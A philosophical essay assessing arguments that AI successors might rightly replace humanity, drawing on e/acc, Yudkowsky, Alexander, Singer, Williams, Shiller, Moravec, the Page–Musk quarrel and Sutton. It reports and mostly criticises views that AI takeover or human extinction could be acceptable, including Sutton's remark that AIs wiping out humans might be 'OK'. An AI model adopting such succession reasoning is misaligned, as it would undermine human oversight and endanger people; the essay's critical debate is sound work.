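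Nobody has good grounds to be very confident about machine consciousness, but some people are, including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, who argues that AIs aren't conscious. The uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone content to see machines replace humans. Someone who gives Seth's view a one in three chance of being right should think there is at least a one in three chance that a world of digital AIs would contain no conscious beings.

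### What conscious machines could still lack

Yudkowsky thinks machine successors could be conscious and still not be worth having. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", he argued that what people care about is complicated, that no short formula captures it, and that leaving out a single part could ruin the rest. His example was a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't get bored. It could find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. The universe would contain plenty of consciousness and pleasure, but most people would think that nearly everything worth having was gone.

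The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It relies on what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A paperclip maximiser could be brilliant at physics and engineering and never find paperclips pointless. It would understand that its makers had wanted something else, but it would have no reason to care.

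The paperclip maximiser shows what is wrong with measuring a civilisation by its power and intelligence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and better thinking, so a paperclip maximiser would build power stations, capture sunlight and improve its processors. It would climb the Kardashev scale, as accelerationists want civilisation to do. A galaxy that used all its energy to plan and produce paperclips could score far higher than humanity on Verdon's formula for the intelligence of a civilisation.

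An accelerationist can fairly object that orthogonality is a claim about which minds are possible, and that the minds companies actually build may be much better. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can discuss grief, justice and jazz, so they seem unlikely to be paperclip maximisers. But knowing what people value isn't the same as valuing it. Successful con men understand their victims' values without sharing them. Developers also train models further after this initial learning, rewarding them for finishing tasks, and later AIs might learn mostly from other AIs.

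Yudkowsky may exaggerate how fragile value is. Human values have changed so much that a Roman senator would have hated the modern world, yet few people today think it is worthless. Yudkowsky's defenders would answer that Romans had the same kind of brain as people today, and so shared the capacity for boredom, curiosity and love. Machines needn't share any of these. History therefore shows only that value survives cultural change, which is much smaller than the change from humans to machines.

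### Alexander's conditions

Alexander doesn't insist that the future belong to biological humans. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he tells two stories about machine successors. In the optimistic one, AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while, some merge, and the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy. They remember humans fondly and have art, philosophy, monuments and political squabbles. The humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to real relationships. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases all records of human history, since those are made of atoms it can use. Alexander expects the default outcome to fall somewhere in between, and he could regard it as "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on the details.

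The founders of effective accelerationism believe that anything smart enough to outcompete humans has to be conscious. If they are right, there is no risk of being replaced by machines that lack consciousness. But Alexander fears that only a tiny subset of useful ways of processing information might produce it. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs lack. This is a fairly weak reason for doubt, because nobody knows whether the waves produce consciousness or merely accompany it.

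He would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly separate individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of the same model, and a society of copies might work more like a hive mind than a nation. Any AI with a goal will study physics, because physics helps with almost everything, but an AI optimised solely for one purpose might have no music or art. Music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and much art may come from the wish to impress other people.

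If humans merged with machines, as Verdon hopes, these questions would be less urgent, but Alexander is confident that this won't happen by default. Surgeons could have implanted swords in people's arms, but nobody wanted them to. For about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time people know how to merge with AI, merging will no longer help them compete. Chess is a narrow test, and people might merge with machines for pleasure or to live longer, as some deaf people already choose implants that let them hear. Still, Alexander's argument counts against Verdon's suggestion to Fridman that humans working with AI might be able to compete with AI alone.

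Alexander's last condition is that machines shouldn't take over by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and seize the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than humans, yet he thinks people would be right to stop them, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. This condition concerns how the successors take over, so machines couldn't meet it by being intelligent or having rich inner lives.

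### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the market research company Emerj, is more enthusiastic about replacement. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a "worthy successor", an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, power to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. About 100 guests attended a symposium he held on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. According to Wired's report, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" to let it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protesting at one of Faggella's gatherings that he wanted AI to be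 a tool for human flourishing.

Faggella's "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from power and intelligence. If orthogonality is true, it doesn't, since a paperclip maximiser could have any amount of both. He needs further criteria, and in an interview with Robert Wright for NonZero Newsletter (2026), he discussed two traits of a worthy successor and whether it matters if AI is sentient. He usually says that a worthy successor must be conscious and must keep developing new powers. He calls these powers "potentia", a term from the philosopher Spinoza, by which he means everything a living thing can do to persist. The cosmologist Martin Rees made consciousness the deciding condition, as the title of his episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory indicates, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

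A machine could conceivably matter more than a person. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some beings might one day deserve priority over humans, as a human does over a frog. The most straightforward case would be a being with much more of something that already counts morally. If pleasure and pain count, for example, a machine capable of far greater happiness might have a much stronger claim to consideration.

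Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, accepts that machines will surpass people in nearly every way that matters but rejects Faggella's conclusion. He argues that this conclusion requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and asks who could make that judgement. This is partly unfair, because a mother can believe, without despising herself, that her daughter will run the family business better than she did. But Shapiro is right that "therefore must take over the cosmos" doesn't follow from "superior", just as humans may matter more than frogs without being entitled to drain every pond.

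Shapiro also doubts that machines will replace humans, because people want to survive and investors won't fund a godlike AI that would get rid of them. He admits that replacement could still come about through a long series of small compromises, and he has no real answer to this except that he isn't convinced. He adds that people might use superintelligence to perfect the human form rather than abandon it, a possibility that Faggella and Verdon tend to neglect.

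### Choosing a successor in a hurry

A fast transition poses no danger to consciousness if the founders are right about zombies, though it might still destroy other things of value. If Seth is right, a fast transition to digital AI would end consciousness wherever machines replaced living things. Yudkowsky would expect almost any unguided transition to lose nearly everything people care about. Faggella welcomes succession, but only if someone finds out whether the successor is worthy before humanity steps aside. That standard is hard to meet, because there is currently no reliable way to check even whether a machine is conscious.

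People can also easily underestimate how many conditions must hold for machine successors to be worth having. Suppose the machines must be conscious, be individuals, care about more than one narrow goal, and not take over by force. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding and the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The conditions are probably linked, so the true figure could be higher, but an accelerationist who thinks each one is likely shouldn't assume that they will all hold.

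Accelerationists could answer that competition will produce many kinds of AI, some of which will surely be conscious and interesting. But competition also eliminates variety, and the kinds that survive may not be the interesting ones. Accelerationists could also say that a human future might turn out cruel or dull too. That is true, but we at least know that humans are conscious and make music.

Their best answer is that we could wait forever for a complete theory of consciousness. Alexander doesn't ask for one. He argues that creating a successor "we can be proud of" takes the same kind of work as being able to trust it with decisions about humanity's fate. If so, alignment research serves both people who want humans to stay in charge and people who would be happy to hand over to the right machines. Accelerationists who hope for worthy successors then have as much reason as anyone else to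 want that research done first.

They could also ask for much less than a finished theory of consciousness. As long as biological humans survive and keep some power, somebody can discover and correct a mistake about machine consciousness. If only the machines remain and they are not conscious, no one will be left to care about the mistake.

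## Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

Many people would still want humans to continue even if machine successors turned out to be conscious, kind and happy. E/acc's founders think this wish is parochial, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* offers two analogies to show why.

### Geocentrism and evolutionary forks

The founders complain that it is "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path. They predict that people will one day look back on such views much as we do on the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe.

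But geocentrism was a mistake about the Earth's position, which astronomers could refute by observation. A person can want humanity to survive without holding any belief that astronomy could disprove. Learning from Copernicus that the Earth orbits the Sun gave his readers no reason to care less about the Earth, since they still lived on it.

The analogy does work against people who think that humans matter most from the standpoint of the universe. The British philosopher Bernard Williams agreed, in *The Human Prejudice*, that this belief has died out or is dying out. But he thought that people who despair at humanity's cosmic insignificance are just as confused as people who boast of its importance, because both assume that there is a cosmic scale on which humans can be ranked. If there is no such scale, humans rank neither high nor low on it, but they are still important to one another.

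By this test, the founders haven't fully escaped geocentrism themselves, because they put intelligence at the centre in place of humans and cite the "will of the universe" as support.

Their other analogy is to evolutionary forks. We are glad that earlier species didn't block the branch that led to us, so it seems inconsistent to stop machines from branching off.

However, someone can be glad of a result without having to support repeating its cause. Millions of people exist only because a war brought their grandparents together, and they don't have to favour another war. Our ape ancestors also had no decision to make, because they couldn't have known that their lineage was splitting. An ape that foresaw what humans would do to the other apes would have had a good reason to object. We are glad that no ape prevented our existence, but largely because we are human and like being here, and the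 founders want us to outgrow that attachment.

Accelerationists can reply that they would welcome the human fork even if they weren't human, because it brought more intelligence into the world. That is consistent, but their argument then depends on their belief in the value of intelligence, and the analogy adds little. Their claim that a permanent ban on new kinds of minds would be stifling is stronger, and people who hold the coexistence view can agree with it.

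### Singer and equal consideration

Accelerationists could make a better argument. People once cared mainly about their own tribe, and many have since learned to care about strangers of other nations and races, so perhaps species is just another narrow boundary. The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known version of this argument on behalf of animals in *Animal Liberation* (1975). The book popularised the word "speciesism", which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. People have since used the word in arguments about AI, and Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly used it against Elon Musk.

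Singer starts from the principle of equal consideration of interests, under which similar interests deserve similar weight, whoever has them. A racist breaks the principle by discounting the pain of people of another race. Singer thinks someone who discounts a pig's pain because it is a pig makes the same mistake. The principle doesn't require treating everyone identically, since a pig has no interest in voting.

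Singer also thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal. In a passage that Williams quotes, he attributes the difference to mental abilities such as self-awareness, reasoning and moral judgement, rather than to species. Beings with these abilities can want to go on living and can make plans that death would ruin. A conscious AI might have the same abilities, so Singer's argument supports the founders' claim that living tissue deserves no special allegiance.

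But equal consideration of interests doesn't support replacing anyone. Living humans want to stay alive, keep their homes and see their grandchildren grow up, and the principle gives these interests as much weight as a machine's similar interests. An AI that killed people to use their land would violate the principle as clearly as a person who tortured conscious machines for fun.

To get from equal consideration to replacement, an accelerationist needs another premise, such as that the best outcome is always the one with the greatest total well-being. On that premise, enough happy machines could outweigh any number of people. Many people who accept equal consideration reject it. For example, a surgeon can take five patients' interests into account and still refuse to kill a healthy visitor for the organs that would save them, because she thinks some things may not be done to a person even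 to increase total well-being.

A machine that nobody builds has no interests to neglect. Some utilitarians think its possible happiness is a reason to build it, but one can oppose speciesism without accepting that claim about creating new beings.

### Williams's question

Williams denied that favouring humans is like racism. He argued that few racists have thought skin colour was a sufficient reason in itself for treating people differently. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character. But when people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they try to rescue them simply because they are human. Williams admitted that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. A critic could say that the prejudice is so deep that nobody can even find an excuse for it.

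In his better argument, Williams asks the critics why self-awareness and rationality should matter if being human doesn't. They might answer that we value these abilities, but we value human beings too. If they answer instead that the world is better for containing such abilities, they are relying on the cosmic scale again. The same question applies to Verdon's "ultimate good". If a civilisation's intelligence is good in itself, why isn't the diversity of insects, which Williams found just as marvellous?

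Utilitarians sometimes answer by imagining an ideal observer who takes in all the world's suffering impartially. Williams replied that anyone who took it all in would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both objected that such an observer would take in the world's happiness too. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams, arguing that no sane being could bear so much pain, whatever pleasures came with it. Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument, because a judge can weigh suffering without feeling it, just as a doctor can tell which of two injuries is worse.

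Williams ended with a story about benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who know our history well and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who has rejected every preference for humans may have no grounds for resisting them. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?" People who resisted would be acting out of loyalty to their species, which he considered a real ethical idea that people already use whenever they give humans special consideration.

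Singer answered, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would decide that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if it were the only way, he said, people should reject their "species instinct". Savulescu wrote that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". He accepted that a person could resist out of self-interest, but as Grau points out, Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally right.

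Savulescu also argued that species is an arbitrary category, since it depends on chromosomes or on who can breed with whom. He imagined discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon. He thought we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and concluded that species can't matter much to us. Grau replied that "human" in Williams's sense is an everyday idea, much older than genetics, and that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human.

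This is a good defence of Williams, but it also helps the accelerationist case. If silicon neighbours can be human, loyalty to humanity doesn't depend on biology, and some machine successors might qualify for it. But they would have to be like the neighbours in the story, who have lived among us all along as friends and colleagues, and outperforming people wouldn't be enough.

People have often used loyalty to their own group as an excuse for lies and violence, as Williams acknowledged. Such loyalty may justify saving a human before a machine, just as parents may save their own child first, but it can't justify cruelty to machines that feel.

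Accelerationists can also say that their loyalty is to intelligence, and Williams has no proof that they are wrong. Grau thinks Williams would have had no real objection to someone who valued sentience and rationality but not humanity, except to point out that those values have no firmer foundation than his own. That is enough to answer the charge of prejudice, because it means that someone who loves humanity hasn't made an error that the accelerationist has avoided.

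### What people would lose without later generations

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, gives another reason for wanting humanity to continue, based on the lives people are living now. By "afterlife" he means the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. Many would also lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer researchers, for example, might see little point in continuing, since a cure may take decades to find and its value lies mainly in helping people for a long time afterwards.

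The asteroid would kill people's children and friends, which could explain the horror on its own. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans are infertile and nobody has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early in this world, but James describes its people as apathetic and despairing. Even food, music and sex have lost much of their appeal. Scheffler finds this broadly plausible. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.

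He concludes from this that, in some respects, the future birth of strangers matters more to people than their own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and nobody treats that as a catastrophe, yet people would regard the end of births as one.

A novel isn't evidence of how people would behave, and Scheffler admits he is speculating. The despair might come from the shock of disappointed expectations, and people who had always known they were the last generation might take it calmly. Scheffler doubts this, but nobody has tested it. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the lectures for Boston Review, objected that Scheffler makes life resemble a Ponzi scheme. If each generation gets its meaning from the next, the last generation will have none, and there has to be a last one some day. The objection is less damaging if later generations supply only part of life's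 meaning. People without successors could then still have plenty of worthwhile things to do, though they would have lost something important.

Accelerationists can accept all this and say that the later generations needn't be human. John Danaher makes this argument in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. Scheffler's infertility case shows that people care about the future of strangers, so a genetic tie to one's own children can't be what matters. Danaher thinks a similar way of life matters instead, with similar values and projects. Robots who cared about knowledge, art and the relief of suffering could carry on that way of life, and might do it better because they would be less vulnerable to disease and decay.

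This argument works for some projects but not others. A mathematician might be delighted if machines finished her proof. A cancer researcher would find little comfort in successors who can't get cancer, and someone who has spent his life keeping a village festival going probably wants villagers to attend it. Danaher also requires that the successors share human values, a condition missing from the founders' *Notes*. He allows that humans and artificial offspring could coexist, so his argument gives people a reason to create new minds but not to end humanity.

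### Killing, childlessness and gradual change

So far, "replacement" has referred to three very different events. AIs might kill the people now living, people might choose to stop having children, or people might change over generations into something else. An argument about one may be irrelevant to the others.

Killing is the easiest case to judge, because it wrongs people who want to live. E/acc's founders don't recommend it, and they usually reply that it won't happen. But Verdon told Hsu that people can only avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to a new world. That standard is too weak, because it would allow painless killing, which still takes away lives that people value.

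Childlessness by choice is harder to judge. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes the main positions in the ethics of extinction. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, so a peaceful and voluntary end might not be bad. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what is lost once humans are gone. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without humanity.

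Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity should die out peacefully to make room for something better. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant capacity, including love and joy, but without human vices or the miseries of ageing. He notes that most people think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, even though the choice also affects who meets whom, and so the people who suffer later would not otherwise have been born. If we have a duty to avoid making future lives worse in such cases, Shiller sees no good reason why we shouldn't also make them better when we would sacrifice little. He thinks land and energy would support better lives if they went to artificial beings, so the "good and decent thing" would be to let humanity dwindle and have artificial children instead.

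Shiller rejects force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. The population could shrink very slowly, which would give people a long time to reconsider. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and it would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to get from eight billion people to none.

The argument depends on replacement doing little harm to the last humans, and if Scheffler is right, the harm could be very great. Shiller answers that they needn't feel lonely or despairing, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. Whether that would console them depends on whether they saw the machines as their successors or only as the next inhabitants of Earth.

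Shiller's argument also depends on scarcity, which is an awkward assumption for accelerationists. The Sun produces about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly twenty trillion times what humanity now uses. A civilisation that captured all of it, as e/acc's supporters hope, could keep all of today's humans at their present standard of living with a tiny fraction of that energy. Competition for land and energy could be fierce long before then, but that is a reason to protect people during the transition. Shiller says that small communities of humans could remain for the sake of diversity, though he thinks a "token number" would be enough.

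The accelerationists' case is strongest if humans change gradually. Verdon expects some people to alter their genes or merge with machines, and if people want each step, it is hard to say who is wronged. Humans have already changed enormously since the Stone Age, and few of us mourn the way of life that disappeared. Scheffler's argument doesn't count against gradual change either, as long as each generation takes up what the last one cared about.

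Small losses can add up, however. If every generation kept 90 per cent of what its parents valued, only about 12 per cent would be left after 20 generations, although no parents would have seen much change in their children. Accelerationists can fairly answer that each generation would also add new values, as ours has. This answer becomes weaker as change gets faster, because people who lived through all 20 steps in one lifetime would see the whole loss.

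| Argument | Living people are killed | People choose to have no children | People gradually change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary forks | No support for it | No support for it | Some support for allowing it |
| Singer's equal consideration | Strongly against | No objection if the choice is free | No objection to changes people want |
| Williams's loyalty to humanity | A reason to resist | A reason to keep humanity going | Depends on whether the result still counts as human |
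| Scheffler's need for later generations | Against | Against, unless machines carry on what people value | No objection while each generation carries it on |
| Shiller's duty to create better lives | Rejects it | In favour | Acceptable, but harder than starting afresh |

### Machines as children

Supporters of machine succession often compare AIs to children. Parents, they argue, expect their children to outlive them, hope they will do better, and would be foolish to resent it. Adoption shows that the bond doesn't depend on genes, and AIs inherit a good deal of human culture because they learn from human writing.

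Comparing AIs to children does show that a successor needn't be biological to count as an heir. But children normally join a family without ending it. Parents who are happy for a brilliant daughter to outlive them wouldn't accept that she should push out her siblings, or that nobody else in the family should have children. People who welcome AIs as humanity's children can therefore still insist that humanity go on having biological children.

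Children also take after their parents in ways nobody has to design. A newborn is born with the potential for love, boredom and grief. Developers have to produce anything similar in an AI through training, and they may fail. Danaher avoids this difficulty by using "offspring" for any human-like being that people create, whether or not it has a special bond with them. This definition is reasonable for his purposes, but it leaves out much of what makes parents glad to give way to their children.

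Accelerationists who take the comparison between AIs and children seriously would also have to change how they treat AIs. They couldn't sell AIs, copy the most profitable ones and delete the rest, because parents don't treat children that way. Verdon expects customers to select AIs for their usefulness, which may be acceptable for tools but not for children. If AIs are conscious enough to inherit the world, they also have a claim against being bought and sold before then.

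### Domination and Tivy's answer

Some critics of e/acc think conquered peoples and farmed animals are a better guide to humanity's prospects than parents and children. Technology has usually been good for the people who had the most of it and has often been terrible for everyone else. Colonisers enslaved people whose minds were equal to their own. Humans took over other animals' habitats and put billions of animals in factory farms. When the weaker side regained some freedom, it was often through superior numbers or the stronger side's mercy, and animals have had only mercy to rely on. Because a superintelligence would differ from us in mind as well as in tools, these critics think humans would be in a position closer to that of animals than to that of conquered peoples.

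The comparison also counts against loyalty only to intelligence or complexity. Conquerors have often said that a higher civilisation was replacing a lower one. If greater capability entitled machines to take over from humans, it is hard to see why it wouldn't have excused those conquests too. If humans are prejudiced when they favour humans, AIs would be equally prejudiced if they favoured AIs.

Accelerationists can reply that the conquerors were cruel because they were human, and that machines needn't inherit greed or contempt. They can also point out, as Williams did, that oppressed people, unlike animals, can speak for themselves and demand reasons. Humans could argue with an AI in a way that pigs can't argue with farmers. These are grounds for hope, but they require AIs that care about such arguments, and competition for profit doesn't reliably produce them.

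Wolf Tivy, whose Palladium essay equated e/acc's aim with extinction, wants people to stop thinking of themselves as creatures in need of mercy. He sees a crisis in humanism, the view that human value and human agency are the foundation of philosophy. If machines surpass people at everything, humanists seem forced to choose between joining the machines' side and freezing humanity as it is. Tivy dislikes both options, because joining the machines means giving up on human agency and freezing humanity turns an open-ended starting point into a dogma.

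Tivy takes Land's argument more seriously than most critics do. Land once politely called him a "monkey socialist" for wanting the economic system to keep serving human purposes, and Tivy now thinks Land was mostly right. Land argues that things people built as means, such as markets, become ends in themselves. Tivy saw a small example in a startup founder who claimed to be defending human interests against the machine, but had put algorithms in charge of key decisions because he thought humans were too easy to corrupt.

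Tivy argues that people should stop worrying about the destiny of the species and pursue their own ambitions. He once asked himself how he would design a computer for a killer superintelligence and imagined a fast, demanding machine with nothing to protect users from themselves. He realised he would rather use that computer than any that companies design for "humans". He concluded that people have projected onto AI the agency they deny themselves, and that they should take it back. If something superior does come to replace us, he would rather we put up a good fight.

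This is a useful reply to anyone who feels that the machines have already won. Land would call it futile, but he can't show that it is, and people who believe him won't try to find out. But it has a serious gap as a way to keep humanity alive, because an engineer who builds AGI to make his fortune is also following Tivy's advice, and e/acc's founders could use the same advice to recruit him. If AGI is as deadly as Tivy says, people will need to restrain one another as well as assert themselves, and they can't do that if each of them attends only to his own ambitions.

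## AI figures who accept or welcome machine successors

Several well-known people in AI have said that the future needn't belong to biological humans, some of them decades before e/acc existed. Their views differ, though news stories tend to report them as one. Some only predict that machines will replace humanity, others would accept this without a struggle, and a few want people to help it happen or at least step aside.

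### Moravec's "descendants"

*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) traces the idea to Hans Moravec, a pioneering roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. "This is the end," Moravec wrote in 1987. He expected machines to become as complex as people and then surpass everything we know, and he thought we could "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants".

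Moravec set out his reasons in *Mind Children* (1988). He drew on the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's suggestion that life began with clay crystals, which used carbon compounds as helpers until the compounds took over. Moravec thought that human culture was taking over from human genes in the same way. People pass on knowledge by teaching rather than through DNA, but so far knowledge has needed human bodies to carry it. He argued that once machines can maintain and improve themselves, culture can go on without the bodies, and our DNA will be "out of a job". He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

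A person could believe this whole theory of how replacement could happen and still be appalled by the prospect. Moravec was not appalled, because he thought of the machines as children. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He added that humanity could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, with tame superintelligences looking after people for a while.

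He also described how people might join the machines by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer layer by layer. But he doubted the copies would do well. In a 1992 essay, "Pigs in Cyberspace", he compared a human mind among AIs to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding beside acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, the copy would have to replace more and more of itself, until little of the original person remained.

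Moravec predicts that machines will replace humans, and he accepts and recommends it. He is blunter than e/acc's founders, who never write that humans should be replaced. He also thought the machines would remember almost everything about us, which the founders don't promise. That is some comfort, but being remembered is not a form of survival.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in Scientific American in 1994 that robots will inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children". In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicted a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them. He expected the war to kill billions, but still leaned towards the builders.

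Wright thinks this tradition became a quasi-religion among powerful people in the technology industry, and that it helps explain why companies keep building something their own staff say could wipe out humanity. It probably explains some of it, but Wright also reports a more common reason, the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first, which people can have without any interest in machine descendants. The headline also goes too far. Andreessen, whom Wright includes, wants tens of billions more humans, and Peter Thiel, after a much-discussed hesitation, said humanity should survive.

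### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Larry Page is probably the most powerful person said to have welcomed digital successors. Everything known about his view comes from other people, chiefly Elon Musk, who fell out with him over it.

Musk told the story again in the first episode of God Coded, an interview series by Tablet magazine, released on 1 December 2026. In Huxiu's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalls staying at Page's house once or twice a month and talking with him about the future of AI dozens of times. They fell out at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, in front of many friends. Musk said people had to make sure that humans, and not only machine consciousness, still existed in the future. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which team Page was on.

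Musk calls this the last straw and says he founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. By his account, Google then had most of the world's best AI researchers, enormous amounts of money and computing power, and a leader who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived.

Musk has an obvious interest in this version, which makes him humanity's defender and explains why he started a rival laboratory. The physicist Max Tegmark also heard him argue with Larry Page, at a party in Napa Valley, and described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark is an ally of Musk, who had given $10 million for AI safety research through Tegmark's institute, but he gives Page's side more fully than Musk does. In his account, Page thought digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the result would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to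 stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form, and he worried that paranoia about AI would delay this. Tegmark confirms that Page called Musk a speciesist.

Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) reports that Larry Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, even in consciousness, and dismissed Musk's attachment to human consciousness as sentimental. Isaacson dates the argument to Musk's birthday party in 2013, while The New York Times dated it to his birthday party in July 2015. Musk and Page talked often, so they may have had much the same argument twice. The later date fits better with Musk's claim that the argument drove him to found OpenAI, which started in December 2015.

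Page has given almost no interviews for years, and there is no known public account of the quarrel in his own words. Musk told Isaacson in August 2026 that he had seen Page the previous weekend, so the two are evidently in touch again.

If Tegmark's account is right, Page both predicted and welcomed a digital future. None of these witnesses reports him saying that humans ought to die out, and digital minds that spread through the galaxy could leave the Earth to us. His reported view is very close to that of e/acc's founders, who make the same argument about space travel and are also impatient with safety worries. The main difference is that Page wanted digital minds to be free, whereas Verdon expects customers to select them for usefulness.

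The insult doesn't fit what Musk says he asked for, because wanting humans to exist alongside conscious machines doesn't discount the machines' interests. It would fit better if he had argued that machine minds could never matter, and in Isaacson's account he may have come closer to arguing that.

### Sutton's argument for succession

Unlike Page, the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued his case in public. He and Andrew Barto developed much of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error. They shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In a 2023 talk recorded for a conference in Shanghai, Sutton told people to "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI", and quoted Moravec's advice to bow out.

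He gave a tidier version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. It has four premises:

1. Humanity has no government or shared point of view that could decide for everyone how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

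Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or to humans whom AI has augmented.

The premises about research are the most secure. The birth canal limits the size of the human brain, and nothing suggests that human intelligence is the highest possible.

Sutton's first premise is true, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. Governments don't have to agree on how to run the world to limit one technology. They saved the ozone layer while disagreeing about almost everything else. Events in September 2026 gave some support to both sides. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the leading laboratories to slow down, and Wright reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. President Trump called it a "SICK conspiracy" for China's benefit. Rival companies can evidently agree that they should slow down, but they may still not do so.

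Sutton's premise about power is the most doubtful. Many academics are more intelligent than the politicians who set their universities' budgets. Sutton could answer that these differences in intelligence are tiny, and that humans do have power over chimpanzees. But intelligence brings a being power only if it uses its intelligence to get power for itself. A superintelligence that reliably did what its owners wanted would make the owners powerful. Whether AIs end up in charge therefore depends on their goals, which Sutton's premises don't mention.

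Sutton's conclusion is also broader than the word "succession" suggests, because it includes a future in which people with AI implants inherit the world. Biological humans may have changed a lot in that future, but they would not have been replaced. Many of Sutton's critics would accept that outcome while opposing a world with no humans, but he puts both in the same category.

Succession could be inevitable without being welcome, as death is, but Sutton gives separate reasons to welcome it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so he thinks building intelligence would be a triumph of science. He also sees succession as part of a longer history in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. All living things so far are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. AIs are designed, and Sutton thinks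 people should be proud of starting an age of design. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and feel horrified.

Patel accepted the four premises but did not share the optimism. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both big changes. A Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

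Sutton replied that how people feel about change depends on how good they think things are now, and he thinks they are pretty bad. He agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always get their way because they were here first. Most people have little say over governments or nuclear weapons as it is, so he would rather they worked on goals closer to home, such as their families. He thought that people who insist on one future for the whole world will end up fighting over it.

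This is a sensible warning against grand plans, but it doesn't answer Patel's question. Protecting one's family is a local goal, and parents can't do it if they ignore a change that might leave their children with no future. "We were here first" is also an unfair description of the objection, because people who want to survive are usually claiming only the right not to have someone else remove them. Sutton told Patel that he would like change to be voluntary rather than imposed, which is hard to reconcile with a succession that will happen whether or not anyone agrees.

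Patel also gave the example of parents, who shouldn't control their children too tightly but do try to teach them good values. Sutton was sympathetic but wondered whether there are universal values that everyone could agree to teach. There may be few, but parents teach their children values without universal agreement, and most would consider it enough to teach an AI not to kill anyone.

Sutton went further in an interview published by The Wall Street Journal in October 2025, saying that there is nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. Asked whether it would be acceptable for AIs to wipe out humanity, he said it would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That is a demanding condition, and he didn't say it was met. Still, he accepts in principle that killing everyone could be justified, unlike Shiller, who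 wants humanity to dwindle peacefully.

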